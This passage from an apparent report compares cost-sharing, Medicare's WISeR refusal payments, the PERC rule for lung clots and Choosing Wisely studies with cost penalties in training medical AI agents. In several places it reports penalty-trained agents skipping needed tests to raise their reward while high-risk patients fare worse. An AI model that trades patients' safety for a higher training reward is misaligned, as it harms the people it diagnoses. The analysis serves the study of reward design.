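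The average participant's health did not suffer, which might suggest that much of the lost care was of little value. But Gruber (2006), in a report for the Kaiser Family Foundation, points out that charges did considerable harm to some groups, especially people with low incomes or poor health, and that each side of the American health care debate tends to quote only the findings that support its position. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public insurance, quotes an article in *Health Affairs* on participants who were both poor and sick. Their blood pressure was less well controlled, enough to raise their yearly risk of death by about 10%. Similarly, on a small scale, the average reward of Murphy and Saenz's agent rose while high-risk patients fared worse.

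*What Does a Deductible Do?* (Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues, 2017) is a more recent study of employees at a large American firm that replaced free health care with a high-deductible plan. Under the new plan, employees paid for their own care up to a yearly limit and much less after that. Total health spending fell by 11.8% to 13.8%, entirely because they used less care. Even after two years, they had not learned to look for cheaper providers. They cut back on imaging, some of which was probably wasteful, but also on preventive services.

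Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that employees spent 42% less while they were under their deductible, after accounting for the price they could expect to face by the end of the year. Of the first year's savings, 49% came from the sicker half of those still under the deductible. For the sickest employees, cutting back was a mistake. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness has a $3,000 deductible and is certain to pass it by the summer. She should treat a $200 scan in February as almost free, because if she skipped it, she would spend the $200 on something else before reaching the limit.

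Murphy and Saenz's agent made a comparable mistake when the immediate price of each question taught it to ask too few.

Charging patients for care is the restraint on people most like a cost penalty, since both make every additional item of care count against someone. The main difference is that most patients have no medical training, whereas an agent can draw on a good deal of medical knowledge about which tests are useful. It may therefore choose what to cut better than RAND's families did. Medical knowledge does not guarantee this, however, because the hospital teams that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied also tested less at every level of risk.

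### Paying firms for refusals

Since January 2026, Medicare has been trying another kind of financial incentive through its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private firms use AI to help review whether selected services meet Medicare's rules. The pilot covers New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, and should last six years.

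WISeR reviews treatments as well as tests, and treatments account for nearly all the spending under review. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* finds that the vast majority of that spending is on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, partly because spending on these products has grown mainly through higher prices, which reviewing each request cannot lower.

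A doctor can ask for approval in advance or provide the service and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* confirms that the firms earn money from refusals. When a firm turns down a request in advance, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the firm's quality. If the average were $2,000 and the firm received a tenth of it after these steps, it would earn $200 for the refusal. The document lists no payment for an approval.

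The American College of Physicians objected to the pilot before it began, warning of unintended consequences and arguing that prior authorization reform should focus on transparency and evidence-based care (*CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process*, 2025).

CMS replies that the payment scheme discourages wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, so the AI cannot turn down a request by itself. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The firm pays to handle each resubmission but can be paid only once per patient for a given service, and it receives nothing for a refusal that is overturned on appeal. CMS also audits the firm's decisions and can reduce its payments or remove it from the pilot.

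These are serious safeguards, but most of them depend on somebody contesting the refusal. If a busy doctor gives up, the firm keeps its payment unless an audit catches the error. The quality adjustment reflects accuracy and speed, so the firm's income does not depend on what later happens to the patient. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) notes that, by law, Medicare can run such pilots only to reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care, so an evaluation of WISeR should look at patients' health as well as savings.

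MedExAgent's reward is better designed in this respect, because the agent earns far more reward for a correct diagnosis than for skipping a test. But nobody appeals on the patient's behalf if the recorded diagnosis is wrong.

### A rule for leaving a test out

A clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) can kill, and its symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, are common. Emergency doctors often start with a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots. A normal result rules out a clot in most patients. But the test's specificity is only 40% to 60%, so about half of people without a clot get an abnormal result and go on to a CT scan.

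Jeffrey Kline's team wanted to identify patients who should not have a D-dimer test at all. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) reports that they used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a testing threshold of 1.8%. If the probability of a clot is below that, testing should do more harm than good. According to BestBETs, the calculation weighs the risk of missing a clot, which may be fatal, against the risks of the scan and the drugs that follow it, such as kidney damage and haemorrhage.

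*PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) quotes an estimate of what would happen if doctors tested 10,000 patients at very low risk. They would find about 30 clots they would otherwise have missed, but cause about 73 serious complications, 36 of them fatal. These figures are extrapolations with wide ranges (from 4 to 69 deaths), but they show how a test that begins with a harmless blood sample can be a bad idea even if it costs nothing.

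The team then looked for a simple way to recognise patients below the threshold. From 21 pieces of information about 3,148 patients, they kept the eight that best predicted a clot. Under the resulting pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC), a patient can go without testing if all of the following are true:

- She is under 50, her pulse is below 100 and her blood oxygen is at least 95%.
- She has never had a clot, does not take oestrogen and has had no recent major surgery or injury.
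- She is not coughing up blood, and neither leg is swollen.

The rule applies only if the doctor already thinks the chance of a clot is below 15%. Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, checked it on 8,138 patients whom doctors had decided to test. A fifth of them (1,666) were low-risk by both the doctor's judgement and the rule. Within 45 days, 15 of these had a clot and one other had died, a rate of 1.0%. The true rate could be as high as 1.6%, just below the threshold, so a threshold calculated with slightly different assumptions might have led to another conclusion.

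These doctors had ordered a test for all 8,138 patients, although in 80% of cases they thought another diagnosis was more likely. Kline and colleagues suspect that fear of a lawsuit over a missed clot is one reason. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* also identifies legal pressure as a cause, especially in the United States. A written rule can help because the doctor can cite it if the patient later turns out to have a clot.

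### The PROPER trial

In two early European studies of PERC, more than 5% of the patients who met all eight criteria had a clot. Freund and colleagues object that those studies used old records and included patients whom doctors had considered at higher risk. They planned the PROPER trial to settle the question. Each French emergency department in the trial used PERC for six months and its usual approach for another six, in random order. Doctors judged all the patients to have a low probability of a clot. *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports the results from 14 departments.

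| | PERC | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 962 | 954 |
| Had a CT scan for a clot | 13% | 23% |
| Clot found at the first visit | 14 (1.5%) | 26 (2.7%) |
| Missed clot found within three months | 1 (0.1%) | 0 |

For every 1,000 patients, the rule avoided about 100 scans and missed about one clot. Patients also spent an average of 36 fewer minutes in the department, and fewer were admitted to hospital.

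The researchers had decided in advance to call the rule safe if it raised the rate of missed clots by less than 1.5 percentage points. That margin was generous, because they had expected the usual approach to miss clots in 1.5% of patients, and it missed none. The upper limit of the result, 0.8 points or eight extra missed clots per 1,000 patients, is more useful.

Doctors using PERC found 12 fewer clots at the first visit, and only one turned up later. The 12-clot difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, most of the clots these doctors didn't find caused no trouble that anyone noticed within three months. This would fit Freund and colleagues' view that doctors overdiagnose small clots. They point out that use of these scans has risen up to fifteenfold in 15 years and doctors find many more clots, but the number of deaths has not fallen.

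A newer trial, MODIGLIANI, adds a second rule for patients who fail PERC. This rule, YEARS, raises the D-dimer level at which doctors order a scan if the patient has none of three warning signs. The trial's protocol, *MOdified DIagnostic strateGy to safely ruLe-out pulmonary embolism In the emergency depArtment*, compares YEARS with a cut-off that depends only on age. YEARS reflects Mungan's idea that the best cut-off for a test depends on how likely the disease was beforehand.

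### Could an agent use PERC?

A developer could write PERC into a reward by penalising the D-dimer and the scan only for patients who meet all eight criteria and whose chance of a clot is below 15%. The agent would then not be penalised for testing a 60-year-old with a swollen leg, even if the source case omitted the test. This is the reverse of exempting a test from the penalty when the complaint is dangerous, and its advantage is that doctors have already tested the criteria on thousands of patients.

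The agent has to collect all eight findings before it can apply the rule. With the penalty of 0.03 per finding in Murphy and Saenz's clinics, that would take 0.24 off its reward, so it might guess instead. The findings that the rule needs should probably carry no penalty.

The other difficulty is that the rule relies on a doctor's estimate that the patient's chance of a clot is below 15%. Of the patients doctors put below 15%, 3.0% had a clot, compared with 10.4% of those they put at 15% to 40% and 31.1% of those they put higher. The rule's safety record depends on doctors sorting patients this well. An agent whose "below 15%" group included higher-risk patients would get worse results from the same eight questions, as the two early European studies suggest. Someone would need to check the agent's estimates against real outcomes before it used the rule.

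### What the Choosing Wisely studies measured

Most attempts to reduce low-value care use persuasion, but publishing good advice is rarely enough. *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services* (Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 131 articles on efforts to implement the Choosing Wisely campaign's recommendations. Circulating the recommendations alone had the intended effect in 13% of cases, compared with 65% for more active measures. Measures with several components succeeded more often than those with one (77% against 47%). Similarly, language models mostly agree with the campaign's advice when asked about a single test, but still order too much when they write a plan.

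Only 17% of those studies had a control group, so some of the successes might have happened anyway. In *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025) reviewed only randomised trials and found 140. The best-supported approach was to teach doctors and then show them figures on their own practice, which reduced the targeted care by about 23%. Adding education for patients may bring the reduction to 30% or more. Results varied so much between trials that a new programme of either kind could have no effect.

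Financial measures have a weaker record. *Interventions to reduce low-value imaging* reports that they had no effect on the number of scans, though few studies had tested such measures.

Hardly any of this research looked for missed disease. Of Raudasoja and colleagues' 140 trials, 14 reported any effect on patients' health, and half of those 14 did so by counting return visits. None of the 14 found harm. Another 17 trials measured whether patients still received appropriate care, and only one suggested a decline. This is somewhat reassuring, but more than half of the 140 trials were about antibiotics and only 15 aimed to reduce laboratory tests. Tests differ from antibiotics in an important way, because a test that seemed unnecessary may reveal a cancer.

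*Criteria for Routine Laboratory Blood Tests in Patients Hospitalized in Cardiology Departments* cites a meta-analysis in which programmes to reduce laboratory testing did not increase deaths, illness or length of hospital stay. It calls these measures insensitive and favours checking directly whether the omitted tests would have changed a patient's treatment. Rare misses are hard to detect by counting outcomes. If a programme doubled the rate of missed clots from one per 1,000 patients to two, a trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

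The direct check is much easier with an agent than with a doctor, because an auditor can reveal the stored results of the tests the agent skipped. When a doctor skips a test, there is no result to reveal.

### Why an agent may cut further than a doctor

The human studies probably understate the effect a penalty can have on an agent, because a trained penalty affects every decision the agent makes, whereas a training session or monthly report reaches a doctor only occasionally and old habits return in between. Raudasoja and colleagues' programmes reduced low-value care by 10% to 35%. On the two harder sets of cases, MedExAgent ordered less than half as many tests as the version trained without a penalty. The lack of visible harm when doctors made modest reductions is therefore weak evidence that an agent could safely make much deeper cuts.

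Doctors also have reasons to keep testing that an agent lacks. A doctor who skips a scan may be sued if the patient has a clot, and has to explain the decision to the patient. These pressures cause much waste, but they also limit how far doctors will go to save money. An agent has no career at risk, and a cost penalty can train away any defensive habits it learned from doctors' writing.

A patient's insistence can be useful information too. Someone who returns for the third time and says this headache is unlike any other may be right, even if they may also just be anxious. Ariel's remark that patients can eventually talk a chatbot into a test suggests that agents respond to pressure. But an agent cannot learn when to give way in a simulator where patients answer questions and never object.
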